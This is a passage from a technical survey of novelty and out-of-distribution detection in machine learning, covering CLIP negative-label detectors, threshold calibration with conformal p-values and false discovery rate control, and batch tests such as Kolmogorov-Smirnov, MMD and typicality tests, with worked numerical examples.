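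A long list of negative labels can also cause false alarms. If a real cat has a similarity of 0.28 to "cat" and 0.20 to each of 2,000 negative labels, the negative labels together reduce the known labels' share to 60%, even though each one is a poor match. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that NegLabel randomly divides its negative labels into groups so that each comparison with the known labels includes fewer of them.

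*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes how the detector chooses its negative labels. NegLabel compares candidate words with the text of the known labels, although CLIP was trained only to match text with images. The paper's detector, InterNeg, instead compares each candidate with photographs of the known classes, using 16 per class. It keeps a word only if the word is further from every class's photographs than that class's own label is. During use, it also converts test images that it classifies as novel with high confidence into extra negative labels.

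The table gives FPR95 in percent, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes. AdaNeg is an earlier method that also learns from test images.

| Detector | Four commonly used test sets | Near novelty |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.9 | 79.0 |
| NegLabel | 25.4 | 69.5 |
| AdaNeg | 18.9 | 67.5 |
| InterNeg | 14.0 | 65.4 |

Choosing better words lowered the average on the four common test sets only from 25.4% to 24.1%. Nearly all the remaining improvement came from the labels built from test images, so InterNeg's result depends on updating the detector during use.

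All four detectors missed most near novelty, probably partly because of how they choose words. *NegAS* (2026), which detects unfamiliar objects within a scene, uses a language model to suggest negative labels and then discards any that are too similar to the known classes, such as "school bus" and "sofa". This prevents false alarms on known objects, but it also removes the words that would best identify a new class resembling a known one. An early method, ZOC, instead used a captioning model to generate labels for each image, but *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the captions often failed to supply useful labels when there were many known classes.

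### What is unseen to a model trained on the web?

With CLIP, the user's list of labels defines the known classes. If the user leaves "dog" off the list, a dog counts as unseen, even though CLIP's training images from the web almost certainly included many dogs with the word "dog" in the caption. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) warns that current tests mostly use common objects, which inevitably overlap with what CLIP learned.

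This matters a great deal to someone looking for a new species or an unfamiliar industrial part, but not to someone keeping everyday objects out of a collection of cats, trucks and airplanes. A detector's success with dogs is little evidence that it will detect things that rarely appear on the web. On the sorting-machine images in the previous section, CLIP-based detectors missed at least 90% of near novelty among almond products.

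Results also depend on where the test images come from. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set, so detectors benefit less from differences between image collections. With EVA02-L, a large pretrained network, the best of 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 1.2% on a common test set of plants and 16.9% on the hand-inspected NINCO images. On the paper's set, the best FPR95 was about 64%, 3.8 times the NINCO figure.

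Training on web data creates the same difficulty for tests of changed conditions. A model may score well on blurred or noisy images because it saw similar ones in training, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C*. They designed six new kinds of distortion that should be rare even in web data. These were hard for multimodal models such as Gemini and GPT-4o, but the best models tested matched or beat the best human observers.

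*OODBench* (2026) found that all the large vision-language models it tested were much less accurate on its hard unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Some open models scored about 40% on the hard images, when guessing would give 50%. A score below chance suggests that the set over-represents images that mislead such models, so it probably exaggerates how often they would fail on unfamiliar images in general. The models tested include LLaVA-NeXT-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B, both from 2024, and their scores are a poor guide to the best models of 2026.

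## Choosing a threshold for individual inputs

A high AUROC does not show where to put the threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes the right threshold but not the AUROC. It also averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates, including many that nobody would tolerate.

Suppose that 80% of novel inputs score above every known input and the other 20% are mixed randomly among the known ones. The AUROC is 0.9, and a threshold with 5% false alarms catches 81% of the novel inputs. If instead every novel input scores above 90% of the known inputs and below the other 10%, the AUROC is still 0.9, but a threshold with 5% false alarms catches none of the novel inputs.

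Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, reports that one detector of small factory defects had an average AUROC of 0.974, which varied by only about 0.006 across three splits of the data. At thresholds set on 150 images of sound products, however, it caught between 45.5% and 87.9% of the defects, depending on the split. These percentages are rough because there were only 33 defects, but a user who had seen only the AUROC would not have expected such a range.

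Some evaluations therefore cover only thresholds that people might use. The *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026), a cosmology competition, averages the detection rate over false alarm rates from 0.1% to 5%. AUROC can still be a reasonable basis for choosing a detector. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on control systems, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest error rate at a fixed threshold for eight of nine kinds of anomaly.

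### The 95th percentile of held-out scores

The usual rule for setting a threshold needs only known inputs. An engineer keeps some of them out of training as a calibration set, computes their novelty scores and uses the 95th percentile as the threshold. With 1,000 calibration inputs, this is the 950th score in ascending order. If future known inputs resemble the calibration set, about 5% of them will score higher and cause false alarms. The rule does not control the miss rate, which depends on which novel inputs turn up.

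Scores on the training data give the wrong percentile because the network was fitted to those inputs. In *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average loss of 0.0068 on its training photographs at the end of training and 0.379 on test photographs. Nearest-neighbour distances on the training data are also misleading, because each training photograph is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

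Training scores are therefore too low, and so is a threshold based on them. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and new inputs from known classes score half a standard deviation higher on average, a threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores will wrongly flag 12.6% of those inputs as novel instead of 5%.

Setting aside a calibration set leaves less data for training. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) studies methods that avoid this by training several detectors on different parts of the known data, then scoring each known input with detectors that did not train on it. These methods use all the known data for both training and calibration, but they take more computation.

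### One threshold or one per class

A single threshold can produce 5% false alarms overall but a much higher rate for some classes. Suppose a calibration set has 100 photographs each of cats, trucks and airplanes, and 15 of the 300 score above the threshold. If 13 of those are cats, one is a truck and one is an airplane, the false alarm rate is 13% for cats and 1% for each of the other classes. Such differences are likely when some classes are harder to recognise than others. Gogulapati's classifier recognised 97.1% of automobiles but only 83.7% of cats, so a single threshold on its confidence would probably flag many more cats than automobiles.

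The alternative is to set a separate threshold for each class. The true class of a new input is unknown, so the detector has to use the threshold for the class the classifier predicts. The engineer should therefore group the calibration inputs by predicted class too.

Each class's separate threshold is based on only a fraction of the calibration data, which can leave very few inputs per class when there are many classes. Separate thresholds can also let more novel inputs through. Raising the threshold for "cat" means fewer unusual cats are flagged, but the classifier usually labels dogs "cat", so more dogs pass as well. A global threshold is safer when calibration data are scarce. Separate thresholds make sense when a high false alarm rate for one class would do real harm, for instance if the classes are groups of patients.

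Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* that error rates can be much higher in some subgroups than overall, and that no method can guarantee the error rate for every possible kind of input without assumptions about the data. As a compromise, they give more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new one.

### Why most alarms can be false

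In the first section's example, only about one alarm in nine was right, because just 1% of the photographs showed dogs. On 10,000 inputs, the same detector, with a 5% false alarm rate and a 60% detection rate, would flag 60 of the 100 novel inputs and 495 known ones, so 11% of its 555 flags would be correct. If $\pi$ is the novel fraction, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

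$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi)\, a}$$

The table shows this share for a detection rate of 60%.

| Novel fraction | 5% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 11% |
| 1% | 11% | 55% |
| 10% | 57% | 93% |
| 50% | 92% | 99% |

When novel inputs are rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of flags that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 100, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the false alarm rate raises that share much more, but a real detector then misses more novel inputs. On the sorting machine, GRAM missed 36% of near novelty at 5% false alarms and 55% at 1%. If 1% of inputs were novel, the stricter threshold would raise the share of correct flags from 11% to 31% but reduce the number of novel inputs caught from 64 to 45.

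### Conformal p-values

The percentile rule has a more exact version. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define the p-value of a new input by its rank among the calibration scores. If there are $n$ calibration inputs with novelty scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, then

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". (Their own formula reverses the direction because their low scores indicate outliers.) If 3 of 99 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. Flagging every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%, on average over calibration sets.

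The proof assumes only that the calibration inputs and a future known input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability makes the new input's score equally likely to take any of the $n + 1$ ranks, so when $n = 99$ it has a 5% chance of being among the top 5. The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself.

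This correction matters when $n$ is small. Only one of the 20 known photographs in the first section's table scored 0.6 or more, so the p-value seemed to be roughly 0.05, but the conformal p-value is 2/21, or 0.095. Similarly, flagging every input that scores above the 19th-lowest of 20 calibration scores would give a false-alarm rate of 9.5% on average. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the same 95th-percentile rule gives 5.1%, so the correction hardly matters.

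The guarantee holds for any detector, including a useless one, because it concerns only false alarms. A detector that assigns random scores has valid p-values and catches 5% of novel inputs. A p-value of 0.04 doesn't mean the input has a 4% chance of being known. Most inputs with low p-values may be known, as the base-rate example shows.

Exchangeability fails if the calibration photographs come from one camera and the new ones from another, or if known inputs drift after calibration. Near-duplicates can also break it, because a thousand consecutive frames of one cat contain much less information than a thousand photographs of different cats.

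### A guarantee on average, or for the calibration set in hand

The conformal guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a user has only one. By chance, that set may contain too few unusual cats, and the threshold will then be too low for as long as the user keeps it.

Bates and colleagues use a known result to describe how much the false alarm rate varies. If the scores have a continuous distribution and the user flags p-values up to $\alpha$, the true false alarm rate follows a Beta distribution:

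$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; n + 1 - \ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

With a target of 5% and 99 calibration inputs, the true rate falls between about 2% and 9% for 90% of calibration sets. With 999 inputs, the range narrows to 3.9% to 6.2%. Lower targets need more data because they depend on fewer calibration scores. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 calibration inputs, a target of 1% can easily produce a true rate above 1.5%.

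A user who wants assurance about one particular calibration set can choose a higher threshold. Deng uses the lowest calibration score that keeps the actual false alarm rate within the target with 95% confidence. With 150 calibration images and a target of 10%, this is the 142nd lowest score, so only 8 images score higher, compared with 15 under the percentile rule.

The extra caution usually lowers the false alarm rate but causes more misses. Across nine combinations of detector and camera setup, average false alarm rates were between 4.8% and 6.8%, below the 10% target. On a second set of images, showing magnetic tiles, one split reached 12.3%. A 95% guarantee allows the rate to exceed the target occasionally.

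The number of calibration images also limits how low a false-alarm rate the threshold can guarantee. With 150 images, even a threshold set at the highest calibration score cannot guarantee a rate below 1.98% at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing 1% requires at least 299 known images, and guaranteeing 0.1% requires at least 2,995.

Bates and colleagues extend the idea to all p-values by increasing each one enough that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, the error rates hold at every threshold simultaneously. With 1,000 calibration inputs, this raises a p-value from 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

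### Limiting the share of wrong flags

Someone who reviews flagged inputs may care less about the false alarm rate than about the share of flags that are wrong. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this share, where the share is set to zero for a batch with no flags. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes controlling the FDR as a way to manage resources, since every flag may need someone's attention.

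The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which takes a batch of $m$ inputs and a target $\alpha$:

1. Compute a p-value for each input.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha k}{m}$$

4. Flag the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. If no $k$ meets the condition, flag nothing.

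Suppose a batch of ten inputs has p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.035 and 0.038, and the other six are above 0.2. With a target of 10%, the limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value exceeds its limit but the fourth does not, so $k$ is 4 and the procedure flags the first four inputs.

A rough calculation shows why this works. If the procedure flags $k$ inputs, its cutoff is $\alpha k/m$. At most $m$ inputs belong to known classes, and each has a p-value below the cutoff with probability about $\alpha k/m$. The expected number of wrong flags is therefore at most about $\alpha k$, which is a share $\alpha$ of the $k$ flags. The cutoff is stricter when fewer inputs in the batch look novel.

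The full proof is harder because the p-values all use the same calibration set, so they are not independent. If that set happens to contain unusually high scores, every p-value in the batch rises. This dependence invalidates some ways of combining p-values into one verdict on a batch. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the FDR at or below the target, on average over calibration sets, provided the known inputs are independent of one another and of the calibration data. The proof does not extend to p-values that give more weight to similar calibration inputs, and *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) finds that the procedure needs a correction for them.

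Bates and colleagues tested ordinary and adjusted p-values on real data, using an isolation forest and a target FDR of 20%. They used a version of the procedure that also estimates the share of known inputs. Outliers made up 10% of each test batch. The table gives percentages, and the 90th percentile is over repeated splits of the data.

| Data | FDR, 90th percentile, ordinary | FDR, 90th percentile, adjusted | Outliers caught, ordinary | Outliers caught, adjusted |
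|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 22.8 | 20.2 | 67.9 | 61.1 |
| Mammography | 28.6 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 5.9 |
| Digits | 26.6 | 17.3 | 41.7 | 9.6 |
| Shuttle | 22.8 | 19.8 | 98.1 | 98.0 |

Average FDR was close to or below 20% for every dataset, as expected from the theory, but an unlucky calibration set pushed it well above that. The adjustment largely prevented this. It lost almost no detections where outliers were easy to detect, but it lost more than three quarters of them on the digits.

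### When the calibration set is too small to flag anything

With $n$ calibration inputs, no conformal p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. If $n$ is 99, the minimum is 0.01, even for an image that looks nothing like any known class. In a batch of 1,000 with a target FDR of 10%, the limit for the $k$-th smallest p-value is $0.0001k$, which reaches 0.01 only at $k = 100$. The procedure therefore flags at least 100 inputs or none. Some flagged inputs can have p-values above the minimum, since 200 inputs with p-values of 0.02 or less would also qualify.

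If 1% of the batch is novel, even a perfect detector will usually flag nothing. All 10 novel inputs get the smallest possible p-value, 0.01, but so do about 10 of the 990 known inputs. That makes about 20 inputs, and the procedure flags inputs with this p-value only if there are at least 100 of them.

Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, give the general condition that the number of flags must be at least

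$$\frac{m}{\alpha (n + 1)}$$

A user needs at least 999 calibration inputs to be able to flag as few as 10 of the 1,000 inputs. Splitting the batch into smaller ones doesn't reduce this number when each part contains the same share of novel inputs, because the number of possible detections falls along with $m$. The number of calibration inputs needed depends on the share of inputs to flag. At a target of 10%, flagging 1% of a batch takes about 1,000 calibration inputs, and flagging 0.1% takes about 10,000.

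A common way around the minimum p-value is to randomise. If $c$ calibration scores exceed the new input's score, and none ties with it, the p-value is a random number between $c/(n+1)$ and $(c+1)/(n+1)$. Deng and Fu prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR with these p-values, but conclude that randomising generally can't replace a larger calibration set.

In the example, the 20 inputs at the minimum now get random p-values between 0 and 0.01, and the procedure flags at least one of them in about 20% of batches. Half of the 20 are known, so on average half the flags are wrong. The FDR is still 10%, but only because the other 80% of batches have no flags and count as zero in the average.

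Deng and Fu prove that giving the smallest random numbers to the inputs with the highest scores can break the guarantee, even in a batch of two. Another approach fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and computes p-values from its tail. According to *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), this removes the minimum p-value and the randomness but leaves the error in estimating the curve. That error is likely to matter most beyond the highest calibration score, where there are no data to check the curve.

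### Certified thresholds and changed images

*ShiftGuard* sets thresholds for a related purpose, limiting wrong labels among the inputs a classifier accepts. It uses only photographs of known classes, so the wrong labels are confusions between those classes, as when a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on both cats and dogs labels a dog "cat".

Gogulapati fixed 21 candidate thresholds for each of five scores, including top probability, entropy and distance to the predicted class's mean. For each threshold, he counted the accepted calibration images and the errors among them. He then calculated a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with those counts. He used three sizes of calibration set, which gave 315 combinations, so he made each bound strict enough for all 315 to hold at once with 95% confidence.

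With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit on the error rate, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846 images, 15 of which had wrong labels. The observed error rate was 1.8%, and its upper bound of 4.0% was within the limit. On 10,000 test images, the entropy threshold accepted 85% with an error rate of 2.05%, while a distance threshold accepted only 62%.

With 250 calibration images, no distance threshold qualified. To certify a 5% error limit at this confidence level, a threshold must accept at least 171 images if none are errors, and more if any are. Entropy could meet this requirement because it ranked nearly all the errors among the least trusted images, while distance ranked some errors among more trusted images. The experiment used one training run and a simple distance measure, so it doesn't rule out better results from other measures of distance.

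The certificate applies only if future images come from the same population as the calibration images. Despite the name, Gogulapati ran no tests on shifted images and doesn't claim that the guarantee holds under a shift. The guarantee also doesn't cover unseen classes. Suppose we added 1,000 photographs of objects from unseen classes to the test images, and the entropy threshold accepted 400 of them. All 400 would be mislabeled, raising the error rate among accepted images from 2.05% to 6.5%, above the certified limit.

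Changed conditions can also invalidate a threshold on novelty scores. If the scores of known inputs follow a normal distribution and fog raises them all by one standard deviation, a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate produces a rate of 26%.

Weighting the calibration inputs can correct for some shifts. If half the new photographs show trucks but only a third of the calibration photographs do, giving the calibration trucks more weight can make the proportions match. The user must know or estimate the right weights, and weighting can't correct for fog if the calibration set contains no foggy photographs. Even with weights, the FDR guarantee may be only approximate. *Almost Controlled* (2026) constructs a case with a 10% target in which the FDR is about $0.1 + 0.188/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ calibration inputs, or roughly 12% when $n = 100$.

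### The cost of a miss and the cost of a review

A 5% false alarm rate is a conventional target, and it may not suit a hospital or a sorting machine. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives two ways to define the goal. A user can fix the false alarm rate and catch as many novel inputs as possible, or assign a penalty to each kind of error and minimise the total.

Suppose each review costs 1 unit and always gives the right answer, and each miss costs $c$. Flagging an input costs 1, and accepting it costs, on average, $c$ times the probability that it is novel. The user should therefore flag the input when that probability exceeds $1/c$. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a review, the user should review any input with more than a 2% chance of being novel, even though most of those reviews will find that the input is not novel.

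GRAM's error rates on the sorting machine show how this affects the choice between two thresholds. The table assumes 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are novel.

| Threshold | Reviews | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | 559 | 36 | 919 | 2,359 |
| 1% false alarms | 144 | 55 | 694 | 2,894 |

The looser threshold is better if preventing a miss is worth more than about 22 reviews. If 10% of inputs were novel, that figure would drop to about 3. The best threshold therefore depends on the fraction of inputs that are novel and on the miss rate, neither of which can be measured from a calibration set of known inputs. Users often have to guess the novel fraction and estimate the miss rate from examples of other unfamiliar classes.

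### Learning a threshold from simulated unseen classes

An engineer can get such examples by treating some labelled classes as if they were unseen. In *Few-Shot Learning with Novelty Detection*, Bjerge, Bodesheim and Karstoft do this for classifiers that learn each class from only one to five images. The classifier computes the cosine similarity between a new image's embedding and each class's mean embedding, or centre. It assigns the image to the class with the highest similarity, and flags it as novel if that similarity is below a threshold.

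To learn the threshold, they use a separate set of validation classes. The similarity between a correctly classified image and its own class's centre serves as an example of a known input. Its similarities to the other centres stand in for a novel input, since they show how the image would score if its own class were missing. They fit a normal distribution to each group and place the threshold at the similarity $s$ where

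$$p(s \mid \text{known})\, P(\text{known}) = p(s \mid \text{novel})\, P(\text{novel})$$

If the two distributions have means of 0.8 and 0.4 and both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is 0.60 when known and novel inputs are equally common. If known inputs are ten times as common, the threshold falls to 0.54, so the classifier flags fewer images as novel.

On handwritten characters, the learned threshold was within about 1% of the best one for the test classes, even though it was learned from different characters. Assuming equal numbers of known and novel inputs made a notable difference when there were more than ten known classes for each novel one. Bjerge and colleagues suggest assuming equal numbers at first, then estimating the true ratio from a sample of real inputs.

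Performance fell sharply as the number of known classes grew. On photographs of moths, the share of novel images detected dropped from 77% with 5 known species to 32% with 40. This may be partly because the method learns from a novel image's similarity to each centre separately, while the classifier in use compares the highest similarity with the threshold. A new moth is more likely to closely resemble one of 40 centres than one of 5.

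A threshold learned this way also relies on real novelties resembling the simulated ones. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), a detector fitted to example outliers, with ImageNet as the known data, missed 5.0% of outliers like those it was fitted to and 35.3% of held-out ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the miss rates were 26.2% and 79.8%.

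## Testing a whole batch for novelty

A novelty score that barely separates a single dog from the known classes can still detect a batch of dogs. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the real dogs had an AUROC of 0.537. If known and novel scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the dogs scored only 0.13 standard deviations higher on average. Scores for individual known photographs vary far more than that, but the average score of 400 known photographs varies by only 0.05 standard deviations. The average for 400 dogs would typically be 2.6 times that far above the known mean, and fewer than one in 200 batches of known photographs would score as high.

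A batch test checks statistically whether a group of inputs, taken together, differs from the known data. A positive result means the batch as a whole is unusual, but it doesn't identify any particular dog as novel. The evidence is much weaker when only a small share of the inputs is novel. If only 5% of the photographs showed dogs like these, a batch would need about 93,000 photographs before its average typically stood out by even two standard deviations.

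### Rare novelty in a large batch

The simplest batch test compares average novelty scores:

1. Compute the novelty score of every input in the batch and take the average.
2. Draw 999 batches of the same size at random from the calibration set and average the scores in each.
3. Count the known batches whose average is at least as high as the new one. Add 1 and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

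Another test counts high scores:

1. Choose a threshold that a known share of known inputs exceeds, such as 5%.
2. Count the inputs in the batch that score above it.
3. Use the binomial distribution to find the probability of a count at least that high if every input had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

Suppose known scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, novel scores have the same spread but a mean of 2, and 5% of the batch is novel. The novel inputs raise the batch's average score by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. With 100 inputs, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it is typically one standard deviation above the average expected from known inputs, which is a z-score of 1.0. With 400 inputs, the typical z-score is 2.0. A test with a 5% false alarm rate flags a batch when its z-score is above 1.645.

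For the count, 5% of known inputs and 64% of novel ones score above 1.645, so about 7.9% of the batch does. The typical z-score is about 1.35 with 100 inputs and 2.7 with 400. If $\pi$ is the novel fraction, $\delta$ the shift in the novel scores, $m$ the batch size, and $d$ and $a$ the detection and false alarm rates at the threshold, the two z-scores are

$$z_{\text{mean}} = \pi \delta \sqrt{m}, \qquad z_{\text{count}} = \frac{\pi (d - a)\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

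The count does better than the average because it ignores most of the random variation among known inputs. In a batch of 400, only about 20 inputs are novel and provide evidence, but the average also includes the random variation in about 380 known scores. Few known inputs score in the tail of the distribution, so the novel ones are easier to detect there.

The table gives the probability of an alarm, in percent, when each test allows at most 5% false alarms.

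| Test | 100 inputs, all known | 100 inputs, 5% novel | 400 inputs, all known | 400 inputs, 5% novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.0 | 28 | 5.0 | 63 |
| Count above 1.645 | 2.8 | 27 | 4.8 | 78 |
| Count above 2.5 | 2.5 | 36 | 4.1 | 85 |

With 100 inputs, counting those above 1.645 loses its advantage because counts are whole numbers. Flagging a batch when nine or more inputs exceed the threshold would wrongly flag 6.3% of known batches, which is too many, so the test has to require at least ten.

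A tail test is less sensitive than a test of the average when every input changes slightly. If fog raises all 400 scores by 0.1, the average rises as much as before and its z-score is still 2.0, but the z-score of the count above 1.645 drops to 1.0. A tail test also fails when novel inputs don't get high scores, as with the dogs whose embeddings lie among those of cats.

Both z-scores are proportional to the novel fraction and to the square root of the batch size, so if the novel fraction is halved, the batch must be four times as large to reach the same z-score. At 1% novel, the average reaches a z-score of 2.0 with a batch of 10,000 inputs, which includes 100 novel ones, whereas 20 novel inputs were enough at 5%.

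### Comparing embeddings directly

A single score can discard the difference between the batch and the known data, so other tests compare the embeddings themselves. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works on one dimension at a time. For each value $v$, let $F(v)$ be the share of known inputs at or below $v$ and $G(v)$ the same share for the batch. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

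$$D = \max_v |F(v) - G(v)|$$

With $K$ dimensions, the procedure is:

1. Run the test on each dimension to get $K$ p-values.
2. Divide the permitted false alarm rate by $K$, which is called the Bonferroni correction. For 5% and 512 dimensions, the limit is about 0.0001.
3. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below the limit.

This test is much weaker when only a small share of the batch is novel. If 5% of a batch is novel, the two underlying curves can never be more than 0.05 apart, even when the novel inputs lie far from everything else. With a very large known sample, a batch of 400 triggers an alarm in one dimension only if the measured gap is at least 0.068. A gap of 0.05 triggers an alarm only if the batch contains about 740 inputs when testing one dimension, 1,200 when testing ten and 2,000 when testing 512.

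Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all dimensions together. It uses a kernel $\kappa(a, b)$, a measure of similarity that is close to 1 for neighbouring embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. For known embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and batch embeddings $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the estimate is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} \kappa(x_i, x_j)}{n(n-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} \kappa(y_i, y_j)}{m(m-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} \kappa(x_i, y_j)}{nm}$$

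The first two terms are the average similarities within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, the terms roughly cancel. A permutation test then gives the p-value:

1. Compute the estimate for the real groups.
2. Pool the embeddings, shuffle them, split them into groups of the original sizes and compute the estimate again.
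3. Repeat this 999 times. The p-value is the share of all 1,000 estimates, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

The true squared MMD is proportional to the square of the novel fraction, so its value for a batch that is 5% novel is 1/400 of its value for an entirely novel batch. The test is also slow on large batches because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size.

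An engineer can also train a classifier to tell the batch from known data:

1. Take equal numbers of known and batch inputs, and split each group in half.
2. Train the classifier on one half of each, with the labels "known" and "batch".
3. Measure its accuracy on the remaining inputs, and use the binomial distribution to check whether it beats 50%.

If 5% of a batch is novel, even the best possible classifier can distinguish batch inputs from known ones with only 52.5% accuracy, because the other 95% of the batch looks just like the known data. In a test on 200 known and 200 batch inputs, that accuracy has a z-score of only 1.0 relative to chance.

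A spectral test compares the spread of the batch along its main directions with that of known data. A novel cluster increases the batch's variance in one direction. If known data have a standard deviation of one in every direction, a cluster that makes up 5% of the batch and lies $\delta$ standard deviations away adds about $0.0475\,\delta^2$ to that variance. Random variation can also increase the variance in some directions. According to random matrix theory, the main directions reveal the cluster only if it adds more than about $\sqrt{K/m}$, where $K$ is the number of embedding dimensions and $m$ is the number of inputs in the batch. With 512 dimensions and 400 inputs, the cluster must be more than about 4.9 standard deviations away.

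### Batch tests on density models

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues checks whether a batch's average log-likelihood is close to the average for known images. They use a resampling method called the bootstrap to set the limit:

1. Train a density model $p$ and average $-\log p(x)$ over its training images. Call the result $\hat H$.
2. Draw many batches of size $m$, with replacement, from known images kept out of training. For each batch, compute the gap

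$$\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(x_i) - \hat H\right|$$

3. Set the limit at the 99th percentile of these gaps.
4. Flag a new batch if its gap exceeds the limit.

The absolute value lets the test catch unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. With the flow model Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. An ordinary t-test on the average log-likelihoods did about as well, so the improvement over a simple likelihood threshold comes more from checking both directions and using a batch than from the bootstrap.

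The test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images, even though every image in them was unfamiliar. This may be because Glow's likelihood hardly depends on which object a small photograph shows. For a model trained on celebrities' faces, CIFAR-10 images had an average log-likelihood even closer to $\hat H$ than new photographs of faces did. A larger batch can't help when the averages coincide. Nalisnick and colleagues instead explain the result by calling CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100, which is less likely because the two collections have different classes.

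Comparing many features of each image, instead of one likelihood, can reveal novelty that the typicality test misses. The typicality test flagged 1% of batches of 25 images of letters when it used PixelCNN, another density model, trained on pictures of clothing. An MMD test that made the more detailed comparison with the same model flagged every batch of ten. The same bootstrap procedure also works with a distance between embeddings in place of $-\log p(x)$, but it misses any novelty that the chosen score doesn't detect.

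Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, make each image's likelihood depend on the rest of its batch. A batch normalization layer subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. The layer computes both from the current batch during training, but in normal use it applies fixed values from the training data. Song and colleagues switched trained models back to training mode and measured how much the likelihoods changed. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a higher number means a less likely image.

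| Model (RealNVP) trained on | Test images | Fixed values | Values from the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 2.44 | 11.10 |
| Clothing | clothing | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Clothing | handwritten digits | 1.74 | 9.47 |

In one of their simplified examples, a feature is always close to −1 or 1 for known inputs and lies between −0.5 and 0.5 for novel ones. A crude model that fits one bell curve to the known values assigns the highest likelihood to values near 0, where the novel inputs lie. Batch normalization divides the novel values by their own standard deviation, which is only 0.29. This spreads them farther from 0, and their average log-likelihood falls from −1.92 to −2.38.

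Song and colleagues turn this effect into a permutation test for individual images, using settings between the two modes. They report that a model trained on clothing detected Japanese characters almost perfectly, although single images from the two sets had nearly identical likelihoods. To test a whole batch, a user can measure the drop in likelihood between the modes and compare it with the drops for resampled known batches. Rare novelty is hard to detect this way too. If 5% of a batch lies two standard deviations from the known mean in some feature, the batch's mean shifts by 0.1 and its standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.09, so the layer's output barely changes.

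### Early experiments with simulated shifts

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared batch tests in *Failing Loudly*, an influential early study. They simulated shifts in handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs by adding noise, rotating and enlarging images, making adversarial changes, and removing images of one class. They allowed each test a false alarm rate of 5%. None of the shifts introduced an unseen class, so the results are only indirect evidence about novelty.

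The table gives the share of shifts that each test detected, by the number of images in the batch. The untrained autoencoder is a network with random weights that reduces each image to 32 numbers.

| What the test compares | Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
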